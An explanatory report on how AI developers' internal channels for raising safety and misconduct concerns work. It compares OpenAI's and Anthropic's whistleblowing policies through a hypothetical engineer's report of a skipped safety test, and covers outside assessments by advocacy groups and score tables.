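# How AI developers' concern-reporting channels work, and how to tell whether they do

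## What a concern-reporting channel is and how a report moves through it

A reporting channel is any route a company sets up for raising a concern outside ordinary discussion with colleagues and managers. At a company that develops AI models, the concern may be an unsafe model, a broken safety commitment or a violation of the law. Some channels are just an email address or a named officer. Others are hotlines, which are phone numbers or web forms that accept anonymous reports and are often run by an outside firm. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, uses the term "whistleblowing function" for the staff, procedures and resources a company uses to receive, assess, investigate and answer reports.

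An engineer at such a company might come to believe that it skipped a safety test it had promised to run. The company's safety framework, its published rules for testing and safeguarding its most capable models, requires that before any release, the model be tested for whether it can help with biological weapons. The engineer notices that the testing team used a version of the model from six weeks earlier, and that the version customers now use has had more training since. She asks about this in the team's chat and gets a vague answer.

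The fullest public description of what could happen next is OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January 2026.

### The steps of a report

The engineer first chooses where to report. Under OpenAI's policy, she can report misconduct to her manager, HR, Legal, the Compliance team or the Integrity Line, the company's hotline. For a safety concern that ordinary discussion has not settled, the policy directs her to Compliance or the Integrity Line. A reasonable belief is enough, even if it turns out to be wrong, and the policy withdraws protection only from people who know that their report is false or misleading.

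Mistakes at intake are hard to repair. A report that calls safety testing "a mess" gives an investigator nothing to check, and OpenAI warns that it may be unable to pursue a report that is too vague. A useful report names the model version, the test, the date and where the results should be. Who receives the report also matters. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, cautions that company lawyers who receive a complaint owe their duty to the company and have no obligation to pass it to the government. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies, repeats this caution in its assessment of OpenAI's policy, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

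The engineer then receives an acknowledgement, which OpenAI aims to send within two business days. Without it, she cannot tell whether her report was lost or ignored, and she may give up, or go to a regulator or a journalist sooner than she meant to.

Before anyone investigates a report, the company has to make sure that the person handling it was not involved in the events it describes. If the head of testing approved the use of the old results, the head of testing cannot judge the complaint. OpenAI says it confirms that there are no conflicts of interest before it routes a report. At Anthropic, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports of suspected breaches of the safety framework go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees that framework, and reports about that officer go to the company's president. Conflicts are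 hardest to avoid when the chief executive approved the release, because nearly everyone who could investigate works for the chief executive. AIWI found no separate procedure in OpenAI's policy for misconduct by senior leaders, though it acknowledged that the company might have one in practice.

Assignment may be the step that matters most for the engineer, because OpenAI has two tracks and her report fits both. Under the policy, an intentional violation of the company's AI safety policies is misconduct, which goes to an investigation team. The policy also lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, as an example of an "AI Safety Concern", which Compliance reviews with subject-matter experts. The misconduct investigator asks whether somebody broke a law or a policy, while the safety reviewers ask whether the right people made the decision with enough information.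 OpenAI states that the safety review is not a formal investigation. The reviewers could find that senior staff knew about the old results, thought the extra training too slight to matter, and released the model on that basis. Even if that decision was sound, the engineer would still not know whether the company had kept to its own rules, which is what she asked.

An investigator then establishes the facts by gathering documents and interviewing the people involved. In this case, those are the test logs, the release checklist and whoever signed it. If only three people opened those logs, the whole team may be able to work out who complained once the investigator requests them. Time is also a problem because the model is already in use, and the steps OpenAI lists do not include suspending a release during the inquiry.

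In a misconduct case, the investigator decides whether a violation occurred, discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, and then agrees on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager." In a safety case, Compliance and the experts either conclude that the right people are already handling the decision or escalate it to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The danger is that a manager who helps decide the outcome may also be responsible for the launch date. AIWI found nothing in the written policy that lets a reporter who disagrees appeal the outcome or go directly to the board committee.

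The next step is feedback to the reporter. In misconduct cases, OpenAI promises an update within 30 days of the initial report, barring extenuating circumstances, and promises to share the outcome as openly as privacy and legal obligations permit. On the safety track, it promises to tell the reporter when the review has ended but sets no deadline. Saying little is partly justified, because the person under investigation also has a claim to privacy. But an engineer who hears only that her case is closed can't tell whether anyone reran the test. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires monthly updates during an investigation, and AIWI did not find that commitment in OpenAI's text.

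A report may not reach the board. OpenAI says that it may notify the board's Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are, and that safety concerns reach the Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". Management therefore decides what the directors see. Directors who hear only about the most serious cases will miss patterns, such as four minor complaints in a year about the same test. SB 53 requires quarterly reports to officers and directors for reasons like this, and AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not explicitly commit to them.

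The last step is a check for retaliation, which is harm done to someone because they raised a concern, from dismissal to quiet exclusion. OpenAI may contact a reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask about it. The policy lists this check among the steps for misconduct and gives retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace as examples of qualifying cases, so an engineer whose report was handled on the safety track may never be contacted. The check may also come too early, since a poor annual review or a smaller grant of shares could easily arrive six months later. Because the policy's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", any dispute would then depend on the manager's motive.

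### Anonymous and confidential reports

Someone at the company knows who made a confidential report and promises to limit who else finds out, whereas nobody at the company knows who made an anonymous one.

Confidentiality depends on people keeping a promise, and that promise can vary by country within one company. OpenAI shares a reporter's information on a need-to-know basis everywhere, but only its appendix for the European Union states that the company needs the reporter's explicit consent to share their name beyond authorised staff, unless the law requires disclosure. Anonymity depends instead on technology and on what the reporter writes. OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify someone who reports anonymously through the Integrity Line, but the report itself can still identify them, for example by describing a meeting that four people attended.

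Anonymity also has disadvantages for the reporter. Investigators can question a named engineer at length and check on her afterwards. If her manager later forces her out, she can show that the company knew she had complained. An anonymous reporter will find that harder to prove if her manager only guessed that she made the report.

Investigators also can't reply to an anonymous letter, so if the engineer forgot to say which version of the model she meant, the inquiry may end there. Anonymous two-way reporting avoids this problem. The engineer fills in a web form hosted by an outside firm, ideally on her own device and away from the office network. She doesn't give her name, and the site issues her a case number and a password. The company's investigator logs in, reads the report and leaves questions, which the engineer can answer later by logging back in with the number and password. Anthropic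 uses a platform from NAVEX for anonymous reports, according to AIWI. At OpenAI, investigators can ask for more information or a meeting through the Integrity Line, and the reporter can refuse.

The arrangement can fail simply because people lose the password or never log in again after filing a report, which leaves the acknowledgement and any later questions unread. Although the outside firm hosts the conversation, the company still investigates the report and decides what to do about it.

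### What a reporting channel is not

Ordinary debate, such as the engineer's question in the team chat, comes before the channel. OpenAI writes that safety concerns are often best raised in research, launch and policy discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. It offers Compliance and the Integrity Line for cases where that route feels unsafe or has not worked. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists separate routes: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for potential violations of its safety framework. Users can email reports of safety issues and "jailbreaks", which are ways round a model's safeguards.

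A bug bounty pays people, mostly outsiders, for finding technical flaws in a product. Someone who shows that a model will give dangerous instructions can collect the money without accusing anyone, whereas the engineer's complaint is about what her colleagues did or failed to do.

A company may also have a legal duty to report safety incidents to a government. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a reference for laboratory staff published by the evaluation group METR, list incident reporting and whistleblower protection as separate parts of the Californian and European rules. Similarly, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, want whistleblower protections to bring out information that developers do not volunteer, and adverse-event reporting to track harm once models are in use. If a skipped test never causes an incident,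 an insider could be the only source of information about it.

Finally, government hotlines are run by an outside authority, which is a public body, such as a regulator or an attorney general, that may receive reports. For example, OpenAI's policy directs staff to the California Attorney General's hotline and tells them they need not notify the company first. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI urged California to consider a designated hotline or office for disclosures about AI. One of its arguments, addressed to the companies, was that a government office that handles sensitive material securely lowers the risk of trade secrets leaking to competitors.

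### Where the form comes from

AI developers' hotlines still look much like the corporate hotlines that grew out of accounting scandals. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. Section 301, which the Journal of Accountancy (2010) reproduces, requires the audit committees of public companies, the board members who oversee the accounts, to set up procedures for complaints about accounting and auditing, including "the confidential, anonymous submission by employees" of their concerns. The law firm Perkins Coie advised clients to draft procedures, decide who would run them, have the audit committee approve them and, if necessary, hire an outside provider to take the anonymous complaints.

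The statute dealt mainly with receiving complaints. Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) observed that neither the Act nor the rules under it specified what an audit committee should do with a complaint after receiving it. Most public companies set up hotlines anyway, but Lipman's *Improving the Flow of Information to the Audit Committee* judged that in most cases these had not persuaded managers to bypass the chief executive or finance chief. The International Organization for Standardization's *Whistleblowing management systems* (ISO 37002, 2021) later provided guidance on handling complaints. It sets out four steps (receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding) based on the principles of trust, impartiality and protection. It is a guideline, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

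AI developers' concern-reporting channels are recent. Anthropic (2024) dates the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023, and OpenAI (2026) dates its Integrity Line to April 2024. A dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements followed in May 2024. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "Right to Warn" letter (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI published the first edition of its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) that October. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and in July the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) began a campaign for developers to publish their policies. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic published its policy on breaches of its safety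 framework in December, and OpenAI issued its revised policy on 12 January 2026. On 1 October 2026, Sinkewicz (2026) relayed news of three dismissals at OpenAI in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. The researchers dispute the accusation, and OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for raising concerns (ETV Bharat, *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*, 2026). Grassley's bill was still pending in early November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026).

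### Three views of what a channel needs

OpenAI's policy puts internal channels first, on the reasoning that a company that hears of a problem early can understand and deal with it. AIWI agrees that good internal reporting catches problems early, but wants companies to publish their policies, and then figures on use and outcomes, before anyone relies on them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by AIWI's founder with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues that a developer under voluntary self-policing shares only what it wants, which is the main reason for giving people who report concerns a route that the company does not control.

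## The companies' case for raising concerns inside first

Companies want concerns raised inside first partly because colleagues are more likely to know enough to judge them. One document rarely settles whether a model is safe to release, so OpenAI (2026) prefers to start with ordinary discussion among people who already have the context. In the engineer's case, a colleague on the testing team may know that the extra training only changed how the model formats tables, or that a shorter test of the final version gave the same result. A state official would need weeks to learn as much, and might not know whom to ask.

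Colleagues can also act on what they hear. If the test needs rerunning, the testing team can start this week, while a regulator would have to write to the company, wait for an answer and find someone who can interpret it.

Concerns are also easier to deal with when staff raise them early. A question raised two weeks before a launch takes somebody an afternoon to answer, but the same question after the launch may mean withdrawing a model that customers have built products on. On this reasoning, a company should want many reports, including mistaken ones. OpenAI's policy fits this, since it tells staff who are unsure whether they have seen misconduct to report it anyway and requires only a reasonable belief for protection.

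AIWI cites evidence that well-structured internal reporting reduces misconduct. It also notes that in 75% of successful cases in 2021 at the SEC, the American securities regulator, the insider had gone to the company first. That figure can't show how often internal reporting works, though, because a problem that the company fixed would probably never have become an SEC case.

AIWI also notes that people who first reported internally made up 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. That high share is partly unavoidable, because a manager can't punish someone for a report he never heard about, and if most insiders report internally first, most victims of retaliation will have done so too. Still, the argument that early reports are cheap for the company leaves out the risk that the person who makes one may lose her job.

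The companies' case also covers decisions that an employee merely dislikes. OpenAI asks the employee to consider whether colleagues made the decision with good intent, on sound reasoning and after meaningful debate. If they did, it writes, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". Two competent researchers can read the same test result and disagree about whether to release the model. If losing that argument were grounds for a misconduct complaint, people would guard their words in meetings where the company wants them to speak freely. But the employee may not have attended the debate that OpenAI asks her to judge. A decision can also meet all three conditions and still be dangerous, because well-meaning people can reason carefully from out-of-date results.

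Staff at several developers were having this kind of disagreement in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had quit and publicly accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. According to The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), a colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google were discussing the same worry in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, and six employees told the newspaper that some staff were urging top executives to pause development. The staff objected to the industry's pace, which breaks no company rule.

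At OpenAI, at least, internal discussions did reach chief executive Sam Altman, who told a staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. But the meeting took place in the same week as Coxon's resignation, so it's hard to say whether those discussions or the public row influenced him. A testing team can rerun a test in days, but it can't remove the obstacles to a pause that the Irish Times also described. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year, they feared antitrust trouble if they agreed a pause among themselves, and Chinese competitors might have overtaken them.

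AIWI gives insiders two questions that help separate these cases: how likely is it that senior management doesn't know about the problem, and does the report fit with what the leadership wants commercially? The companies' argument is strongest when management is unaware and the remedy is cheap. It is much weaker when management already knows and the remedy is to miss a launch date, because the company then learns nothing new from the report and acting on it would be expensive.

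### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI built this reasoning into its policy of 12 January 2026, which was still on its website in July. The policy has separate tracks for misconduct and AI Safety Concerns, and OpenAI makes different promises for each.

| | Misconduct | AI Safety Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did someone break a law or a company policy? | Are the right people making the decision, with enough information? |
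| Who handles it | An investigation team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
| Acknowledgement | Within two business days, as a target | No stated deadline |
| News for the reporter | An update within 30 days of the report, barring extenuating circumstances | Notice when the review has ended |
| Where it can go next | The board's Audit Committee, depending on seriousness | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |
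| Later check for retaliation | Possible for certain types of case, 30 to 45 days after closure | None stated |

Compliance is the common point of entry. It manages the Integrity Line, tracks each concern, finds experts who can assess it, tries to make sure they do so in time, and tells the reporter what it can about the outcome. Staff can also report misconduct to the company's security investigators. Managers have a duty to take concerns seriously and pass them on promptly.

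OpenAI prefers that people talk first but doesn't require it. Staff can take a safety concern to Compliance or the Integrity Line "at any time", so the engineer could skip the team chat and still comply with the policy.

The employee can't get a formal investigation through the safety track, so there may never be a decision on whether OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI warns staff that because people can disagree about safety in good faith, not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction.

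The label also affects procedure. OpenAI describes the conflict-of-interest check, document gathering and interviews only for misconduct reports. Compliance may well take the same steps for a safety concern, but a reporter who thinks the review was careless cannot point to a written step that was skipped. She is still protected from retaliation, because OpenAI extends that protection to anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention.

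A review has advantages because nobody is accused. Colleagues are likely to explain a decision more frankly when nobody's job depends on the answer, and reviewers can focus on whether to change the decision instead of whose fault it was. For many safety problems, nobody is at fault anyway. If a new model turns out to be better at writing malware than anyone expected, an inquiry into misconduct would be a strange response. A review suits a concern about a judgement that is still open, but not the engineer's concern, because whether the company kept a promise is a yes-or-no question.

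Breaching the company's own safety policies counts as misconduct only if it is intentional, so which track she ends up on may depend on intent, which nobody knows yet. It usually takes an investigation to establish that, but if Compliance treats her report as a safety concern because nothing in it points to intent, nobody may ever look for it. She can reduce that risk by including anything that suggests a deliberate choice, such as the message in which somebody decided to use the older version.

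The law may give her another way onto the misconduct track, since OpenAI counts even unintentional violations of law as misconduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. If the skipped test breaches a legally enforceable commitment, it is a potential legal violation as well as a safety concern, and OpenAI says an investigation team will lead on credible allegations of potential legal violations. OpenAI doesn't explain in the policy how it would sort a report that fits both descriptions.

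### How the policy changed after 2024

OpenAI's first published version of the policy (2024) was three pages long, against 13 for the current one. It already had the Integrity Line and a ban on retaliation. It also separated misconduct from other complaints, but it sent anything about "business or policy decisions", including research plans and product launches, to the teams that managed the subject. An engineer's complaint that a launch was unsafe could therefore have gone to the people launching the product. The most important improvement for safety concerns is that the 2026 version puts Compliance and subject-matter experts between the engineer and those teams, and names the senior bodies to which they can escalate.

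The Legal department had a bigger role in 2024, when it ran an address that staff could write to and answered questions about the policy. Reporters had no deadlines to rely on, and only those who gave their names got feedback, case by case. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of developers, OpenAI chose the answer that it had no specific timelines for acknowledging, updating or resolving reports. The two-business-day and 30-day commitments are new, as is the promise to tell anonymous reporters when a safety review has ended. AIWI counted eight of its 13 recommendations as significantly or partly met, though OpenAI told AIWI that it had started the revision before receiving them.

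Some of OpenAI's newer wording is weaker. In 2024 its list of things to report included violations of company policies on AI safety, with no mention of intent, whereas its 2026 list of misconduct says "intentional violations". This change may matter less than it seems, because in the older policy OpenAI promised to investigate only breaches of law, regulation or the employee handbook, which might not have covered a breach of the Preparedness Framework either. OpenAI also dropped an explicit rule against trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. It now says that it can't access the identifying metadata and will respect requests for anonymity. The technical barrier is useful, but it doesn't stop a manager from trying to guess who made a report, which the old rule forbade.

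A request that staff not carry out their own investigations was also removed. This may help the engineer a little, because she has to look at some logs to write a report that anyone can check, and under the old wording she might have wondered whether even that was allowed.

OpenAI used to say that it "does not prohibit" reports to outside authorities. It now says that staff are always free to make them and are protected when they do, and it has added Congress and the California Attorney General to its examples of such authorities. OpenAI thus strongly prefers that staff raise concerns inside first, but they don't need permission to go to the government.

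The policy's exception for reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies and legislatures doesn't clearly extend to anyone else, including nonprofits. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around 1 October 2026, it accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Common Dreams' *Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers* relayed a spokesperson's statement that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI identified neither the organisation nor the information, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers had a safety concern or whether they had tried the Integrity Line before sharing anything.

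### Anthropic's route for breaches of its safety framework

Anthropic has a channel for complaints that it isn't following its Responsible Scaling Policy. Before the company published anything about how the channel worked, one of its employees described in a public discussion what he would do if he had to use it.

He began by saying that he wouldn't actually use the formal route. He would post in whichever Slack channel seemed right, as people there occasionally did when they "just wanted to check" something, and he was confident that colleagues would welcome more serious concerns too. If he did need the formal route, he would remember that there was a shortcut link but not its name. While writing, he found the link by searching and added a few alternative names so the next person could find it more easily. It led to a two-page document on the policy's scope, the people it covered and the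 procedure, with a link to an outside platform for anonymous reports. He could open that link from his own device, and even after leaving the company, and use the platform to upload documents and exchange messages without giving his name.

By default, the employee's report would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Sam McCandlish. If he didn't trust that officer, he could take it to the board, where his contact would be Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Readers of his account pointed out that a complaint about the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would then go to his sister. The employee answered that he would email another board member, and would suggest adding that option. He also admitted that if only one person could have written a report, the company could do little to protect that person beyond promising not to retaliate.

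His account is useful because it is mundane. It shows that an employee could find the channel within minutes, and it fits the companies' view that most concerns are handled in ordinary conversation, with the hotline as a backup. But he trusted his employer and stopped at the text box without submitting a report, so his account doesn't show how Anthropic treats a report once it receives one.

Anthropic published the policy in December 2025. By then Jared Kaplan was Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about him went to the president. AIWI noted an unusual passage in which Anthropic says it regards raising such concerns internally as legally protected activity. That could matter a great deal to someone dismissed after an internal report, but the statement could be based on several laws, and AIWI wanted to know which one Anthropic meant.

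Anthropic (2026) quickly revised the policy, releasing the new version to staff in February and to the public on 24 March. Its change log, which runs to late May, lists no later revision. The revised policy also lets staff report by email and choose between senior recipients. It adds quarterly updates to the board and tests of the hotline. The tests are worth doing because a broken form produces no complaints, which can be mistaken for good news.

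The revision also created a way for employees to ask informally about possible breaches, and these conversations don't count as reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 8 July 2026, commits the company to investigate each report promptly, correct what it substantiates, document the report and the findings, and tell the board about it in the next quarterly update. If every question had those consequences, an employee who only wanted to know whether the rules allow a six-week-old model would be opening a case against her colleagues, and many people wouldn't ask. Keeping questions separate from reports makes it easier to ask, which fits the argument for reporting early.

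An informal question, however, carries none of those commitments. If the person she asks wrongly says that the older model is fine, the matter may end there, with no finding and no entry in the figures that go to the board. She may even believe that she has made a report. Someone who wants an investigation should say in writing that she is making a report. The same confusion could arise at OpenAI, where telling a manager is one of the listed ways to report misconduct, but raising a safety worry with the same manager may just be part of normal discussion.

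Anthropic now promises staff a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The quarterly updates cover every report, substantiated or not. When the company substantiates a report involving a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and may also tell the public.

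If the engineer had worked at Anthropic and its framework had required her test, the company would have owed her an investigation and a documented finding, even if she couldn't show that anyone meant to break the rules. At OpenAI, the same complaint could end as a review of who made the decision. But OpenAI's safety track is broader than Anthropic's channel for its framework, because it accepts almost any concern about a model, including ones that breach no commitment.

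The value of a promised investigation depends on how much the framework requires. Anyone can check some requirements, such as Anthropic's duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months assessing the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. The framework also relies on a roadmap of safety goals that the company describes as ambitious and open to change. Anthropic's commitment is to report whether it has met those goals, so an employee who reports a missed goal may learn that missing it was not a breach.

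An older review, from October 2024, shows what small breaches look like. In it, Anthropic disclosed several shortfalls in its first year under the framework. For example, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The company judged that the risk was minimal, described the lapses publicly, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Someone who favours internal handling could accurately call this a success, because people inside noticed minor slips and dealt with them without fuss. A sceptic could reply, also accurately, that the company judged its own lapse and then loosened the rule it had missed. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had encouraged rushed testing, which is plausible but would have been hard for outsiders to assess.

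Staff can only report what they can see. Under its framework, Anthropic expects employees who read the unredacted Risk Reports to object if the public version hides too much. Until July 2026, it shared the unredacted reports with all staff who held regular clearance. It now guarantees them to at least 200 employees and gives everyone else with regular clearance a minimally redacted version. The company said it made the change because some material is sensitive and its staff has grown. Two hundred is still a lot of potential critics, but it will matter who they are, and the framework lets Anthropic choose them.

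Anthropic describes its anonymous channel as one for violations of commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Other wrongdoing falls under separate policies, which the company had not published when AIWI wrote in December 2025. That same month, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53. The framework covers offensive cyber capabilities, which the capability thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy currently do not. An employee who thinks the company skipped a cyber evaluation would therefore first have to work out which framework required it.

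### What other developers have disclosed

Less is public about the other companies. The main source is the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, in which companies described their own arrangements by choosing from set answers, so their responses are easy to compare but hard to check.

Google DeepMind replied that Google's code of conduct is public and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. In January 2026, AIWI still counted it among the companies that had not published their policies. Both can be true, because a code of conduct establishes that staff may report, while the procedure is generally set out in other documents. Google DeepMind's stated commitments were the strongest in the survey. It said that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that reporters can go to senior leaders or regulators if it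 misses those deadlines. It also said that its whistleblowing function includes AI experts, which would address the worry that investigators lack the context to judge a safety concern. OpenAI said that its function could consult AI experts elsewhere in the company.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said that it has a policy but keeps it private, and it gave no reason. By its own account the policy covers violations of laws and regulations and none of the other concerns on the institute's list, which included breaches of a company's own safety framework and pressure to suppress safety concerns. Staff can report to their manager, Legal, HR or a public authority. They can do so anonymously, but the policy specifies no technical measures to protect their identity and sets no deadlines. An xAI engineer with a safety worry that broke no law would have to rely on the ordinary conversations that the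 companies recommend, without a stated channel behind them if those conversations failed.

All four developers that answered in detail, including OpenAI and Anthropic, claimed that their investigators can look into senior management and hire outside experts without approval. They agreed on this even though their other answers differed considerably.

Before Anthropic published its policy, an employee defended keeping it private. He argued that releasing it would prove little, because what matters is whether the company follows it, and that preparing internal documents for release takes time and invites misreadings. He was right that a company with a good written policy can still have a bad system. But a published deadline or named recipient can help staff decide whether to use a channel and applicants decide whether to join the company.

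Even less information is available for Meta and Microsoft, because the institute released no survey answers from either company. In January 2026, AIWI listed Meta as not having published a policy yet. Stelling and colleagues found that Microsoft's safety framework mentions a role similar to an executive risk officer but doesn't describe it in detail. Of the 12 developers they assessed, only Anthropic documented such a role in detail. At most of the others, an employee who found a breach of the framework could not tell from the document which executive is responsible for it.

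## The case for publishing policies and results

Someone choosing between jobs at OpenAI and Meta can read OpenAI's 13-page policy on raising concerns before deciding. Meta shares its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy only with the people it covers, so a candidate would have to take the job to read it. In July 2025, AIWI launched Publish Your Policies, a campaign against this kind of secrecy, on Capitol Hill. More than 35 signatories joined, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics.

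AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's main statement, argues that nobody can judge a hidden reporting channel. Only insiders can see many of the risks of AI, so the public depends on them to speak up, and both groups need to know whether doing so is safe. Employees can in principle read their own company's policy, but AIWI's interviews suggest that many don't know or understand it, and that some feel uneasy asking about it. If the policy is published, they can read it at home without anyone at work noticing.

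AIWI also argues that publication makes channels better, because regulators, journalists, researchers and job applicants can compare them and press the weaker companies to improve. Most of its evidence, however, suggests only that a working channel is worth having. In a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells compliance software, a third of those that had lost money to misconduct said they had uncovered over 80% of the loss through their reporting channels. AIWI also cites research linking more internal reports to fewer fines. Neither finding comes from comparing companies that publish their policies with companies that don't.

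Publication is common in other industries. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, publishes its policy, as do Heineken and Tata Steel. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies that AIWI cites, 54% also published statistics on their cases. Some companies published only after a scandal, and AIWI counts Volkswagen and OpenAI among them.

### AIWI's levels

AIWI grades how much a company discloses about its channel, not how good the channel is. At Level 0, the company confirms that it has a policy, gives a contact address and makes a general promise not to retaliate. At Level 1, the company publishes the policy itself, including who may report what, how investigations work, how long they take and whether the promises are legally enforceable. AIWI treats these items as examples, not a strict checklist, since it put OpenAI at Level 1 even though its policy has no appeals process.

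Level 2 requires evidence of how the channel works in practice. This could include the number of reports and their outcomes, complaints of retaliation, and the share of reports made anonymously. AIWI also suggests surveying staff on whether they know about the channel, understand it and would use it. A company would still reach Level 2 if its figures showed that people who reported concerns were unhappy.

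AIWI asks every developer to reach at least Level 1. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that two of nine developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had published related material, such as codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral said it had a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but the institute found no public copy of the policy. No developer had reached Level 2. AIWI's table still showed Anthropic below Level 1 in June, but the table looks out of date, because AIWI had welcomed the publication of Anthropic's policy six months earlier.

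Anthropic may be the closest to Level 2. AIWI called it the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its channel, though Anthropic didn't specify what it would measure. Anthropic had also informally given METR some information about the channel's use, for a review of Anthropic's safety framework.

### AIWI's verdict on OpenAI

Because OpenAI published its policy, outsiders could examine it line by line. AIWI compared the 2024 version with Transparency International's principles and the EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU law. Its reviewers included the academic who convened the group that developed ISO 37002. They credited OpenAI with allowing anonymous two-way reporting and covering contractors as well as employees.

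They also found seven weaknesses that they thought would deter well-informed insiders. They objected to the Legal team's large role and saw no sign that the board was accountable for how the channel worked. Reporters had no promise of feedback, and couldn't tell which complaints would trigger an independent investigation or who might learn their names. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025) also criticised the Legal team's role. It added that most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that they could lose lucrative future payouts if it did.

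At-will employment also weakens the policy's ban on retaliation. If a company's policy bans punishing reporters but their contracts allow it to dismiss them at any time, AIWI thinks the contracts will probably prevail. A dismissed reporter would then have only whatever protection the law gives her.

AIWI considered five of its recommendations critical and judged that OpenAI's January 2026 policy at least partly met three of them. OpenAI had given Compliance the central role, created a separate category for safety concerns and set deadlines. It had not made its promises against retaliation legally binding. It also had not ruled out withholding discussions of a report under attorney–client privilege, the right to keep communications with its lawyers out of court. An employee suing over her dismissal might therefore never see the messages that explain it. AIWI also found no performance indicators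 for the channel. It concluded that well-informed insiders might still avoid the channel, especially for reports about senior leaders or catastrophic risks.

AIWI rightly warned readers not to conclude from these faults that OpenAI's channel was worse than its competitors'. It also argued that the other companies' systems were unlikely to be stronger, because none of them had published a policy. But a company may keep a decent policy private out of habit or legal caution. If Google DeepMind keeps to the deadlines it described to the Future of Life Institute, it gives people who report concerns more certainty than OpenAI's 2024 policy did.

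### How the Future of Life Institute scores policies

The Future of Life Institute also scores companies that have published nothing. Its analysis has 29 items in five categories: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, governance of the system, and provisions specific to AI. Most of the items come from ISO 37002, the EU directive and guidelines by the International Chamber of Commerce. The institute scores each item from 0 to 10 and gives a 0 where it found no information. AIWI supported this work, so the two organisations' judgements are not fully independent.

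The institute has now scored companies three times. The winter edition came out on 2 December 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), about six weeks before OpenAI's new policy.

| Overall score out of 10 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
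| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | not scored | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | not scored | not scored | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 |

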